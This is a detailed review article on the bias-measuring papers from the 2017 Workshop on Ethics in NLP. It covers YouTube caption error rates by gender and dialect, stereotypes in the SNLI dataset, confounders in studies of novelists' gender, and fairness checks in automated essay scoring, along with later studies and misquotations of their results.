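# Bias measurement papers at the 2017 Workshop on Ethics in NLP

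## Which papers at the 2017 workshop measured bias, and what did they mean by the word?

Natural language processing (NLP) researchers build and study computer systems that handle human language, such as speech recognisers, translation programs and essay-marking software. They wrote little about the ethics of their work until the mid-2010s. The First ACL Workshop on Ethics in Natural Language Processing, held in Valencia on 4 April 2017, was an early attempt to change that. It was part of EACL 2017, the conference of the European chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

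Most of the thirteen papers dealt with principles, research protocols or professional practice. Three measured bias and reported results. *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (Tatman, 2017) compared how often the captions got words wrong for men and women from five English-speaking regions. *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences* (Rudinger, May and Van Durme, 2017) examined stereotypes in sentences that crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) had written for a training set. *These are not the Stereotypes You are Looking For* (Koolen and van Cranenburgh, 2017) used Dutch novels to show how researchers go wrong when they compare male and female authors. A fourth paper presented software that others could use to look for bias in automated test scores.

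### The workshop and what came before it

Dirk Hovy, Shannon Spruit, Margaret Mitchell, Emily Bender, Michael Strube and Hanna Wallach organised the workshop. Their introduction to the proceedings, *Ethics in Natural Language Processing* (2017), lists overgeneralisation, dual use, privacy, bias in models, underrepresentation and fairness among the subjects of the submissions. They chose four papers for talks, eight for posters and one for a demonstration, and gave each talk a discussant from another specialty. They hoped to start a recurring theme at NLP conferences. Strube wanted computational linguistics to adopt the standards of medical research, according to *The Dark Side of Natural Language Processing* (2017), a notice from HITS, the Heidelberg institute where he worked.

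Koolen and van Cranenburgh spoke in the morning session on gender, right after Brian Larson, whose paper was about using gender as a variable in NLP research. Tatman and the Rudinger team presented posters in the afternoon.

NLP research had rarely discussed ethics before the workshop. For *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, Hovy and Spruit (2016) searched the association's archive of papers for words beginning with "ethic" and found only three results: a panel discussion, a book review, and an article mostly about legal and quality issues of datasets. They attributed this to the texts NLP had long studied, mainly newswire and novels, which were so far removed from their authors that research on them was unlikely to affect any individual. Social media posts are more closely tied to the people who write them, so research on them is more likely to do so.

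Hovy and Spruit also used the term *exclusion* for when a model learns from one population's language and then performs worse for everyone else. They used *overgeneralisation* for when a model draws conclusions about people that its data cannot support. Their example is a message that congratulates someone on retiring at thirty. That mistake is funny, but the same error rate would be serious in a system that guessed religion or sexual orientation. They suggested that developers ask whether a false answer would be worse than none. They also worried that if studies repeatedly found one group's language hard to process, people might come to see the group itself as difficult or abnormal. The University of Washington course slides *Societal Impact of NLP* credit the paper with raising awareness of the discussion in English-language NLP circles.

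Two other teams had published in 2016 on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. According to Rudinger and colleagues, Tolga Bolukbasi's team showed that stock embeddings carry gender associations and proposed ways to remove them, while Aylin Caliskan-Islam, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan found in embeddings the same harmful associations that implicit association tests detect in people. The audience in Valencia, where Bryson gave one of the invited talks, therefore already had good reason to think that a system which learns from text will pick up the stereotypes in it. Tatman could also cite earlier reports of unequal speech recognition, though they differed on whether it worked better for men or for women.

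### Three uses of one word

Tatman uses "bias" to mean a difference in how well a finished product works for different groups. The captions are biased if they contain more errors for one group of speakers than for another, whatever the reason and even if nobody holds a stereotype. She suspected that the system's training data underrepresented some speakers. She could not check this because the system is proprietary, but her measurement does not depend on it.

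Rudinger and colleagues looked for bias in a dataset rather than a product. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contains about 570,000 sentence pairs for training systems in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers read the caption of a photograph, without seeing the photograph, and wrote a new sentence that was definitely true of the picture, might be true, or was definitely false. The caption is the premise and the new sentence is the hypothesis. The team distinguished two ways stereotypes can enter such a corpus: *caption bias*, which is already in the premises, and *elicitation bias*, which enters the hypotheses because of how the crowdworkers were asked to write them. To look for elicitation bias, they used word counts to find which words in the hypotheses were associated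 with words such as "woman" or "Asian" in the premises. They deliberately kept their method independent of any model, so it doesn't show what a model trained on the corpus would do.

In their study of novelists, Koolen and van Cranenburgh use "bias" to mean errors on the researcher's side. They distinguish *dataset bias*, where the texts by men and by women differ in some other, uncontrolled respect, from *interpretation bias*, where the researcher accepts a result because it fits common ideas about men and women. They take an example from earlier work on online reviews. Men and women review different products, such as cars and makeup, so phrases of measurement that seem to mark an author as male may instead mark the review as being about a car. A study could therefore count the phrases correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. The kind of product is a confounder, a variable that differs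 between the groups compared and could itself produce the observed difference.

The terms are easy to confuse, since "dataset bias" in the paper on novels has little to do with the bias that the SNLI study found in a dataset. For example, a corpus could contain no stereotyped sentences and still compare men's thrillers with women's romances. Different evidence would also count against each kind of bias. Equal error rates in a larger sample of speakers would count against Tatman's finding. Evidence that the stereotypes were already in the captions would count against a claim of elicitation bias. A difference between male and female novelists that remained after every sensible control would weaken the suspicion of a confounder, though Koolen and van Cranenburgh would still object to explaining it by the nature of women and men.

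### Fairness in automated scoring

*Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring* (Madnani, Loukina and colleagues, 2017) is about software that predicts the score a human rater would give to an essay or a spoken answer. Such software can affect who gets a university place. Four of the five researchers worked at Educational Testing Service, the organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL examinations. They preferred the word "fairness" and took its definition from educational testing. A test measures a *construct*, meaning a set of related knowledge, skills and abilities, and it is fair if differences in scores come only from differences in those skills. For example, people whose first language uses the Roman alphabet have an advantage in a test of English comprehension. This is allowable because reading the alphabet is part of what the test measures, whereas an advantage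 that came from the test taker's gender would be unfair.

On this definition unequal average scores do not prove unfairness. The team expected some gaps between groups simply because society distributes education and money unequally. What a developer has to find out is whether anything outside the construct contributes to them. Their program, RSMTool, runs the checks automatically. The developer supplies the *features* of each response (measurable properties, such as a value for its grammar), the human scores and, where available, the group each test taker belongs to. RSMTool then does the following:

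- It plots how each feature is distributed in each subgroup. Groups with different scores will differ in their features too, so it also compares the average feature value of people from different groups who received the *same* score, a method called differential feature functioning.
- It measures how closely machine scores match human scores, for everyone and for each subgroup separately. The measures include correlation, percentage agreement and the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the average machine score and the average human score in units of standard deviation.
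- It tests whether a feature is merely a stand-in for something like essay length, by correlating the feature with the human score after removing the effect of length.
- It sets two versions of a scoring system side by side, so that a developer can see what an update does to each group.

For their demonstration, the team used essays from a public competition sponsored by the Hewlett Foundation. The data included no information about the writers, so the researchers made up a native language for each one. They preferred public essays with simulated labels to real records that they could not share. In the resulting plots, essays labelled "Hindi" had lower grammar values at every score level. Because the labels were invented, the plots only illustrate what a warning from the program looks like and are not evidence about Hindi speakers. The finding on length does not depend on the labels. Every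 feature carried some information beyond length, but length accounted for a substantial part of some features' performance.

Madnani and colleagues treated a flagged difference as the start of a review, since the cause might be an irrelevant feature or a skill that human raters notice and the program leaves out. Tatman had less need for caution in interpreting the gaps she found, because an English exam is supposed to separate people by their English, while video captioning is not supposed to grade accents.

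### Word error rate and Cohen's d

Tatman reports results as word error rate (WER), the usual measure in automatic speech recognition (ASR), in which a computer turns recorded speech into text. WER is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words actually spoken. Suppose someone says "please call the lawyer about the water bill", which is eight words, and the caption reads "please call a lawyer about water bill now". The system has substituted "a" for the first "the", deleted the second "the" and inserted "now". Three errors in eight words give a WER of 0.375, or 37.5%. WER can exceed 100% because a system can insert any number of words.

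In a side experiment on the pitch of one voice, Tatman counted 9 errors in 434 words and reported a word error rate of 0.002. The correct figure is about 0.02, or 2%.

A gap between two groups also needs a scale. A difference of two percentage points may be large if everyone within each group scores about the same, and trivial if individuals vary widely. Cohen's d, the effect size that Koolen and van Cranenburgh report, is the difference between the two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

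d = (mean of group A − mean of group B) / pooled standard deviation

Among the word categories that Koolen and van Cranenburgh selected for display, pronouns show the biggest gap. In their collection of popular novels, pronouns made up on average 12.58% of the words in books by women (standard deviation 1.90) and 10.14% in books by men (standard deviation 2.10), a difference of 2.44 points. For groups of similar size, the pooled standard deviation is close to the square root of the average of the two variances, which here is about 2.00. Dividing the difference by the pooled standard deviation gives a d of 1.22.

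Few readers have a feeling for what 1.22 means, but under two assumptions d converts into a plain probability. Assume that scores in both groups follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that both have the same standard deviation σ. The means then lie dσ apart. Now draw one member of each group at random and subtract B's score from A's. The result again follows a normal distribution, with mean dσ. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, 2σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. A scores above B whenever the result is positive, and the chance of that is

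P(A scores above B) = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

When the means are equal, a random novel from one group has a 50% chance of scoring higher than a random novel from the other. When they differ, the chance for the group with the higher mean is 56% at d = 0.2 (the size from which Koolen and van Cranenburgh treat an effect as more than negligible), 64% at d = 0.5 and 71% at d = 0.8. For the pronouns it is about 81%, so a novel by a man would still have more pronouns than a novel by a woman in roughly one random pair out of five. An effect can be statistically significant and still be of very little use for guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a particular book.

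The Eticas Foundation also cites Tatman's work in this pairwise form. It repeats a figure from her earlier analysis of 50 videos, from 2016. If a man and a woman were picked at random from the sample, there was an almost 70% chance that the captions were more accurate for the man. By the formula, that corresponds to a d of about 0.7.

The formula can mislead, however, when its assumptions fail. Error rates cannot fall below zero, and in a small sample they may be far from bell-shaped. Groups can also differ in spread. Koolen and van Cranenburgh found that in fifty novels nominated for literary prizes, men's and women's use of words for the body differed in variance but not in mean. Some men used these words less than the women did, and a similar number used them more. When the means are equal, d is zero and the formula gives 50%, even though the two groups write differently.

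### How a later survey classified the papers

Later work examined how loosely the word "bias" was used. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in NLP systems and recorded what harm motivated each one and what its technique measured. They used an existing distinction between *allocational* and *representational* harms. Allocational harms arise when an automated system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. Representational harms arise when a system shows some groups in a worse light than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist. Stereotyping is a representational harm, and Blodgett and colleagues also counted unequal system performance for different groups as one.

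Their main complaint was that researchers seldom explain which system behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They found that 23 of the papers gave only a vague motive or none. The stated motive also often didn't match what was measured. For example, 30 papers invoked allocational harms, but only four had a technique for measuring or reducing them. The phrase "racial bias" was used for both text *about* a group and the treatment of text *by* its members. The Valencia papers divide in the same way, since the SNLI study examines sentences about women and minorities, while Tatman's examines a system's errors on speakers' own words.

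Two of the four papers appear in the survey's lists. Blodgett and colleagues put the motives of the SNLI study under stereotyping and "questionable correlations", their term for links between a system's behaviour and language typically associated with a social group. They put its technique under questionable correlations alone. This seems fair, because counting which words occur together reveals an association, but a person must still judge whether the association is a stereotype. Rudinger and colleagues admitted that their own experiences and beliefs influenced that judgement. Blodgett and colleagues list allocational harm among the motives of the paper on automated scoring, but again put its technique only under questionable correlations. This is harsher but defensible, because RSMTool compares features and scores and doesn't examine the admissions decisions that follow from them.

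The survey may understate the SNLI study's contribution in one respect. Blodgett and colleagues regretted that so few researchers look beyond a system's predictions and data to earlier choices, such as the guidelines given to annotators. The SNLI study's idea of elicitation bias concerns such a choice.

Koolen and van Cranenburgh's paper is missing from the lists, although its title contains both of the survey's search words, "bias" and "fairness". Blodgett and colleagues may have classed it as work that uses NLP to measure social bias in texts or in the world, which they excluded. Still, the University of Groningen's record for *These are not the Stereotypes You are Looking For* showed 36 Scopus citations in March 2026.

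Tatman is absent because the survey covered only written text, but its criticism applies to her in part. She did name the Deaf viewers who depend on captions. She then discussed employers who use speech analysis in hiring and warned that unequal accuracy there could amount to illegal discrimination, although her data concern only captions. Blodgett and colleagues found that 16% of the papers they read moved in the same way from an immediate harm to a more distant one involving jobs or resources, often without measuring the distant harm. Researchers still study the narrower question about captions. Jimenez and Kern (2026) do so in *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System*, which examines a service that offers a single automatic option for all the varieties of Spanish spoken in twenty-one countries.

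## Were YouTube's automatic captions less accurate for women and for Scottish speakers?

In Tatman's sample of 80 YouTubers, the captions contained more errors for women than for men, and more for Scottish speakers than for people from any other region. Researchers have since repeatedly found that speech recognisers work worse for some dialects and for Black speakers. But the gap between men and women disappeared in Tatman's follow-up, and later tests have found more errors for women in some cases and for men in others.

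### Eighty people reading a word list

Tatman needed speakers whose dialect she could identify, so she used "accent tag" videos, in which people say where they come from, read out a list of words and answer questions such as what they call gym shoes. She searched YouTube for the genre and the name of a region, and took eight men and eight women from each of California, Georgia, New England (Maine and New Hampshire), New Zealand and Scotland. A phonetically trained listener checked only the word-list captions by hand. Tatman then calculated each speaker's word error rate (WER).

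The word list is a difficult test. Its 62 entries, including "caramel", "pecan" and "aunt", were chosen because people pronounce them differently, and the list lacks the sentence context that speech recognisers normally use to distinguish similar-sounding words. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to captions on ordinary speech, but they do allow a comparison between groups, since everyone read some part of the same list.

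Tatman showed the results by region as plots. Jimenez and Kern give them as numbers in their paper on Spanish captions:

| Region | WER, women | WER, men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 38% | 30% | 8 |
| New Zealand | 60% | 27% | 33 |
| New England | 49% | 37% | 12 |
| Georgia | 56% | 37% | 19 |
| Scotland | 52% | 55% | −3 |
| All regions | 51% | 37% | 14 |

Scotland has the highest average error rate because of its eight men, whose captions had an error rate of 55%, against 27% to 37% for men from other regions. Captions for Scottish women had fewer errors than those for women from New Zealand or Georgia. Jimenez and Kern write that Tatman found a difference of 25% between Scottish and Californian English, but in their own table that is the difference between the men. The difference is 14 points between the women and about 20 between the regional averages.

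The gender gap depends just as heavily on New Zealand. Its sixteen speakers account for almost half of the overall gap of 14 points, and the gap among the remaining speakers is 9 points. Tatman wrote that the gap was largest in New Zealand and New England, although by these numbers it was larger in Georgia than in New England.

Tatman argued that neither a small population nor poverty seemed to explain the Scottish result, because New Zealand has only about 80% of Scotland's population and almost the same income per head, yet its speakers got more accurate captions. She had little information about the speakers' age, education, class or race, and chose not to guess their race from the videos. Any of these could differ between the groups of eight speakers from each place.

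### Checking the statistics

Tatman analysed the error rates with a linear mixed-effects regression, which estimated the effects of gender and dialect while accounting for other sources of variation, including the year of the video. The year could affect accuracy because YouTube generates captions soon after a video is uploaded, and speech recognition improved over the five years the videos covered.

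Tatman then removed gender, dialect or both from the model and measured how much worse it fitted the data, using a χ² (chi-squared) value that is larger when the fit changes more. The value was 31 without gender, 14 without dialect and 31 without either. Adding an interaction, which lets the gender gap differ between regions, improved the fit, with a χ² of 16. She reports p < 0.01 for all four comparisons.

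Converting a χ² value into a probability requires the degrees of freedom, the number of parameters by which the two models differ. Tatman gives 5 every time, which is right only when both factors are removed. Gender accounts for one parameter and dialect for four, because the model compares four regions with a fifth that serves as the baseline. The interaction also accounts for four.

For dialect, the mistake affects whether the result meets the threshold Tatman reports. A χ² of 14 with the printed 5 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.016, which misses it. With the correct 4 degrees of freedom, p is 0.007, so her conclusion stands.

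The repeated 31 is harder to explain. Every region has equal numbers of men and women, so removing gender and dialect together should worsen the fit more than removing gender alone. One of the two values is probably a copying error. Tatman put her data and code online, so someone could refit the models.

A more serious problem is that the analysis doesn't control for recording quality. Tatman added an effect for each speaker to control for it and for how clearly people spoke, but each speaker supplied only one recording and one error rate. With a single measurement per person, a model can't separate a speaker's usual error rate from chance variation, so the added effect controls for nothing. If the women in these videos tended to have noisier recordings than the men, the resulting difference in error rates would appear as an effect of gender.

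The main gender result doesn't depend on the regression. Tatman also reports t(78) = −3.5, which fits a direct comparison of 40 women with 40 men. Dividing the 14-point gap by 3.5 gives a standard error of 4 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6 to 22 points. The effect size follows from the same number:

d = 3.5 × √(1/40 + 1/40) ≈ 0.78

The gap between men and women corresponds to a 71% chance that a randomly chosen man has more accurate captions than a randomly chosen woman. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a gap in a sample of this size. In Tatman's own data, the evidence was stronger for a gender difference than for a dialect difference.

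### Pitch, noise and a gap that did not return

Women's voices are higher on average, and earlier studies had found high-pitched speech harder to recognise. To test this, Tatman recorded one American woman reading the list in a quiet room with an ordinary headset. She shifted the pitch up and down in steps of 20 hertz, as far as 60 hertz each way, and uploaded all seven versions. Pitch made no significant difference, but YouTube got only about 2% of the words wrong, which left little room for a difference to appear. The experiment therefore neither supports pitch as an explanation nor rules it out. The Economist's *In the world of voice-recognition, not all accents are equal* (2018) nevertheless attributed the gender gap to women's higher voices.

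The average woman in the accent videos had an error rate of 51% on much the same words that produced the 2% rate, so the difficulty of the list can't be the main cause of the errors. Tatman suggested that the 2% rate was lower because the software had improved or because the slow, careful reading had helped. She also mentioned loudness as a possible cause of the gender gap.

Rachael Tatman's preferred explanation for the differences in accuracy was unbalanced training data. As evidence, she pointed to well-known public collections of recordings such as TIMIT, in which about 69% of the speech comes from men, and Switchboard, which underrepresents women, Southerners and people without a college education. She also argued that women's voices are not inherently harder to recognise, because earlier recognisers had done better for women.

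Google had already disputed Tatman's 2016 blog analysis of 50 videos, for which she checked more than 1,500 words of captions. According to the Eticas Foundation, the captions got on average 47% of a woman's words right and 60% of a man's. The journalist Selena Larson reported the company's reply in *Research shows gender bias in Google's voice recognition*. Google objected that the sample was small and that Tatman had not explained how she chose it. It said that it trained its software on speakers of different genders, ages and accents, and that in its own 2015 test the error rate was 10% lower for females. That test came from a paper on recognising children's speech, so it doesn't refute a result about accent videos, but it does show that the direction of the gap could depend on the test.

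The 2017 workshop paper answered the complaint about sampling, but a second paper from the same year undermined its finding about gender. *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech* (Tatman and Kasten, 2017) compared YouTube's captions with Microsoft's Bing Speech on four dialects of American English, using recordings from a dialect archive instead of people's own videos. Neither system had a reliable gender gap. YouTube's error rates did differ significantly by dialect and by race, and were lowest for white speakers and for General American, the accent that Americans tend to regard as neutral. Bing's rates differed too, but not reliably. The Economist left out that qualification when it reported that both systems had more trouble with Black and mixed-race speakers.

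The lack of New Zealanders in the new study doesn't explain why it found no gender gap, since the three American regions alone had an average gap of 13 points in Tatman's first sample. Recording conditions are a more plausible explanation, and Tatman came to suspect them herself. When a host of the Vocal Fries Podcast mentioned a gender bias, she replied, "I couldn't replicate that result". She thought the problem had been the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning how loud a voice is compared with the background. Women speak slightly more quietly on average, so the same background noise covers more of what they say. Biometric Update published a similar explanation from her in 2018.

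Tatman suspected this but had not tested it. The idea is consistent with a gap that appears in home-made videos but not in other recordings. If she is right, women filming in noisy rooms would still get worse captions, and the product would still be biased by the definition in her workshop paper. But the gap would no longer be evidence that the training data contained too few women.

### How a 70% chance became "70% more likely"

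While Tatman was distancing herself from the result, an inaccurate version of it was spreading. In 2016, she had reported an almost 70% chance that a random man in the sample had more accurate captions than a random woman. This was a correct interpretation of her effect size, a Cohen's d of 0.7.

Caroline Criado Perez's book *Invisible Women* gave a different version of this finding. The passage, reproduced in the blog post *You've gone ultrasonic again* (2019), says that Tatman found Google's software "70% more likely to accurately recognise male speech than female speech". In an interview for Scientific American's *The Pitfalls of Data's Gender Gap*, Criado Perez reversed the comparison and called the software "70 percent less likely to recognize a female voice than a male voice". *Is Siri Sexist?* (Cawley, 2019), which covers UNESCO's report on voice assistants, *I'd Blush If I Could*,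 quotes the book's version as research from the University of Washington.

Tatman's percentage compares pairs of speakers, and it would be 50% if there were no gender gap. The misquotation presents it as a ratio between men's and women's chances of having a word captioned correctly. Her averages put that ratio at 1.28 (60% for men divided by 47% for women), so the captions got about 28% more words right for men. If the software had been 70% more likely to recognise men's words, the men's average would have been 80%, and if it had been 70% less likely to recognise women's, the women's average would have been 18%.

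Criado Perez also told Scientific American that the cause was a voice database with far too many men in it. Tatman had only suspected this, and by then she had a different explanation.

### Later tests of dialect, race and gender

Later research strongly supported the findings on race. In 2020 Allison Koenecke's team tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and all five were significantly less accurate for Black speakers than for white ones, according to *Modeling Gender and Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Harris, Mgbahurike and colleagues, 2024). The gap remained when speakers said identical phrases, according to *Lost in Transcription* (Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman, 2026), so differences in vocabulary or grammar can't account for it. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) likewise concludes from a 2022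 study by Wassink and colleagues that the problem is mainly how recognisers handle pronunciation. On gender, however, Koenecke's team found the reverse of Tatman's gap. The systems were significantly less accurate for Black men than for Black women, according to Built In.

Harris and colleagues studied gender and dialect together. They assembled 13 hours of podcasts with 92 speakers of Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Chicano English and Spanglish (a mixture of Spanish and English). People with experience of the three minority varieties corrected the transcripts, since an outsider might mistake a dialect form for an error. The researchers ran several freely available speech recognisers on the recordings without training them further.

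Every recogniser did best on Standard American English. One of the smallest models had an error rate 57 points higher for African American Vernacular English than for the standard variety, and 77 points higher for Chicano English. Women mostly had lower error rates than men. With the most accurate model, a version of OpenAI's Whisper, the rates were 21.5% for podcasts with only women and 32.8% for podcasts with only men. Men did better only among speakers of Standard American English. Each minority variety had nine or ten speakers, so the results for men and women within a variety are tentative, but the advantage of the standard variety is consistent across models.

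The direction of the gender gap can also depend on which company made the software. Jimenez and Kern reprint results from Nina Markl's tests of Google and Amazon software on nine varieties of English from Britain and Ireland. Amazon's error rate was higher for women in seven varieties, and Google's in only three. In Belfast, for example, Amazon got 56% of women's words and 34% of men's wrong, while Google got 19% of women's and 21% of men's wrong. This pattern would not appear if some quality of women's speech made it harder for every recogniser.

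Jimenez and Kern ran their own test of YouTube's captions by uploading recordings of 278 Spanish speakers from seven countries and comparing the captions with human transcripts, sentence by sentence. The error rate was 20% for women and 21% for men, and gender on its own had no significant effect. Rates by country ranged from 16% for Puerto Rico to 24% for Argentina. Each speaker contributed several sentences on average, so it makes sense to include a separate effect for each speaker in the statistical model, unlike in Tatman's study.

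The evidence for dialect bias in this study is weaker than its title suggests. The loudness of the recording was the strongest predictor of errors, and once Jimenez and Kern included loudness in their model, no country differed significantly from Mexico, their baseline. The groups also differed in more than dialect, since the Mexican recordings were public talks, those from the other countries were mostly scripted sentences, and Puerto Rico was represented by five women and no men. The smaller gaps also don't prove that YouTube has improved since 2017, because this study tested a different language and a different kind of speech.

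Caption errors can also harm the person speaking. Kadoma and colleagues showed 207 Americans short extracts from talks by Indian entrepreneurs, with AI-generated voices in either an American or an Indian accent. Each participant saw one extract with accurate subtitles and one with realistic errors taken from Google Meet. Errors lowered the speaker's average rating by about half a point on a five-point scale, for example from 3.98 to 3.48 with the Indian accent. The drop was about the same for both accents. People whose accents cause more errors would therefore be rated lower more often, even by viewers with no prejudice against the accent. All the speakers were men, so the experiment didn't test whether errors lower women's ratings by the same amount.

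Recent papers still cite Tatman's gender result without mentioning that she later failed to replicate it. Jimenez and Kern, for example, report only the higher error rate for women, and Kadoma and colleagues state without qualification that recognisers are biased by gender. Harris and colleagues do cite Tatman and Kasten, but as evidence that gender gaps vary with the speaker's language, although that study tested only American English. *Voice recognition*, a page for general readers on the website This Is Gendered, does report that the second 2017 study found no significant difference between men and women.

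## Did crowdworkers write stereotypes into a major training set?

Some crowdworkers wrote stereotypes into SNLI. The dataset contains openly prejudiced sentences about Black people and Muslims, and crowdworkers' word choices also varied with the gender of the people in the caption. It is less clear how common stereotypes are in SNLI, how many came from the captions, and whether they made any trained system worse. When researchers later gave the same writing task to language models, the models produced similar gender stereotypes.

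### The writing task

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built SNLI because existing NLI datasets were too small to train neural networks well. They took most of their premises from Flickr30k, which has about 160,000 captions for 30,000 photographs. About 2,500 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the hypotheses, three for each caption: a true one (labelled *entailment*), a possible one (*neutral*) and a false one (*contradiction*).

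The instructions gave the example caption "Two dogs are running through a field", for which a worker could write "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the possible one and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one. The possible sentence needs an invented detail, here the stick. Elicitation bias could enter at this step, because a worker who had to invent a detail about a woman or an Asian man had only the caption and their own ideas about such people to draw on. Caption bias would already be present if, for example, the captions described women cooking more often than men.

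Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label about 10% of the pairs, and at least three of the five labels matched for 98% of those pairs. This checked only the labels, so a prejudiced sentence with a fitting label would pass.

### Counting which words go together

Rudinger and colleagues chose words for people that cover the types of discrimination recognised by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, such as age, sex, religion and national origin. For each of these words in a premise, they looked for the hypothesis words with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI). PMI compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

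PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Here a is a word in the caption and b is a word in the crowdworker's sentence. The probabilities come from pairing each word of a caption with each word of the sentence about it and counting the pairs.

In an invented example, a corpus has 1,000,000 pairings. "Woman" is the caption word in 20,000 of them, "knits" is the hypothesis word in 50, and 10 contain both. If the words were independent, we would expect 20,000 × 50 / 1,000,000 = 1 pairing to contain both. The actual number is ten times that, so the PMI is ln 10, or about 2.30.

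The team ignored combinations that occurred fewer than five times and listed the five or ten words with the highest PMI. Their code can also exclude hypothesis words that already occur in the caption, so that copying does not count.

A high PMI can arise by chance, so they added a likelihood ratio test. It compares how well the counts fit the assumption that the two words are independent with how well they fit without that assumption. The formula in the paper has sums where it needs products. Rudinger and May corrected this on the web page for their code, where they state that the code and the results used the right form:

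Λ = ∏ [P(x) P(y)]^C(x,y) / ∏ P(x,y)^C(x,y)

In this formula, x is 1 for pairings that include the caption word and 0 for all others, and y is 1 for pairings that include the hypothesis word and 0 for all others. C(x,y) is the number of pairings with each of the four combinations of x and y, and the products run over all four. If the words are independent, −2 ln Λ approximately follows a χ² distribution with one degree of freedom. In the invented example of "woman" and "knits", it is about 30, and a value that large would occur by chance less than once in ten million tries.

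With so many word pairs to test, some would appear significant by chance, so the team used the Holm–Bonferroni procedure with significance thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. The procedure compares the smallest p-value with the threshold divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with the threshold divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value is too large to pass.

PMI determines which words appear in the lists, and it tends to be higher for rare words. The test determines only which words are marked as significant. Suppose "smiling" is the hypothesis word in 5,000 of the invented pairings, 300 of them with "woman". If the two words were independent, the expected number would be 100, so the PMI is only ln 3, about 1.10, and "smiling" ranks below "knits". But "smiling" has 200 more pairings with "woman" than expected and a test statistic of about 270, while "knits" has only 9 more pairings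 than expected. Misspellings such as "wemon" and "gril" also reached the published lists because PMI favours rare words.

### Which words the crowdworkers used

The clearest patterns were about gender. Words associated with women included "hairdresser", "gossip", "husbands", "bikinis" and "smile", while those associated with men included "workers", "cowboys", "computers" and "engineers". Girls were associated with "cheerleaders", "dolls", "pigtails" and "selfies", and boys with "fighting", "recess" and "league". All of these associations passed the significance test. Rudinger and colleagues describe talkativeness as a stereotype of women but not men, although "gossip" also appears in their list of words associated with men in false sentences, where it was not significant.

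Gender stereotypes seemed especially strong in the sentences crowdworkers wrote when asked what might be true. The team suggested that this prompt leaves writers the most freedom and may itself invite stereotypes.

The patterns for race and nationality were weaker. Food words, such as "rice" and "shrimp", were associated with Asian men. For many groups, the top words included the names of other groups, because workers often made a caption false by changing the person's ethnicity.

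Some individual sentences are recognizable as stereotypes without statistics. For a caption about an African American man looking at butchered meat outside a building, a worker wrote the false sentence "A black man is in jail". For a caption about Muslim worshippers marching towards Mecca, the possible sentence was "The Muslims are terrorists". Neither caption mentions crime or violence, so the prejudice must have come from the workers. A reviewer of the paper suggested that some workers tried to make their false sentences outrageous.

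### Captions or crowdworkers?

The word lists are weaker evidence of elicitation bias than these examples. "Smile", "workers", "cowboys", "computers" and "fighting" come from the lists for definitely true sentences, and these associations may well be caption bias. A definitely true sentence has to follow from the caption, so a caption about men with laptops could lead a worker to write "computers" whatever the worker thinks about men.

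"Gossip" and "engineers" come from the sentences that might be true, so they are better evidence. But if more captions described women talking together than men, workers might write "gossip" more often about women even if they would write it just as readily about men in the same scene. Rudinger and colleagues acknowledged that the two sources of bias may not be fully separate. A cleaner test would give workers captions that differ only in gender.

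The lists also can't show how common stereotypes are, because the team chose the query words and, for lack of space, printed only a subset of lists that exhibited harmful stereotypes. They put the code and all the queries online, so readers can check the rest. They also concluded that the hypotheses contained religious stereotypes, but the printed tables have no religious terms, and the only evidence in the paper is the sentence about Muslims.

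The team also did not train a model. They inferred that biased word associations would probably lead many kinds of model to overgeneralise. They acknowledged that stereotypes in sentences labelled neutral might do no harm, because the label means that the stereotype does not follow from the caption. But they argued that a model might treat neutral statements as equally likely to be true or false, which would be worse for groups subject to negative stereotypes.

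They also warned against concluding that SNLI has few racial or religious stereotypes. Gender stereotypes may stand out because gender is more visible in photographs, and there may be too little data on other groups to detect stereotypes about them.

### Guessing the label without the caption

In 2018 two teams showed that the writing task had left other patterns in SNLI. They trained programs to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, which should be nearly impossible if the label depends on how the two sentences relate. Always choosing the most common label is right 34% of the time. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues reached 67% with a simple text classifier in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues reached 69% with a neural network in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Rudinger and Van Durme co-wrote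 the second paper, which tested ten datasets and found that the method did better than always choosing the most common label on six.

The programs succeeded because workers used shortcuts. To make a sentence false, they often wrote "nobody" or said someone was sleeping, since a sleeping person can't be doing whatever the caption describes. Gururangan and colleagues traced some shortcuts to the example in the instructions. "Animal" and "outdoors", for instance, are typical of true sentences, and both appear in the sample answer. When they retested existing NLI systems, the best one was 93% accurate on the pairs their classifier had got right and 73% accurate on the pairs it had got wrong.

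These results support the general idea behind elicitation bias, that the way researchers ask for sentences affects what people write, but they aren't evidence of stereotyping. Workers often made a true sentence by replacing "woman" with "person", a shortcut that worked against stereotyping.

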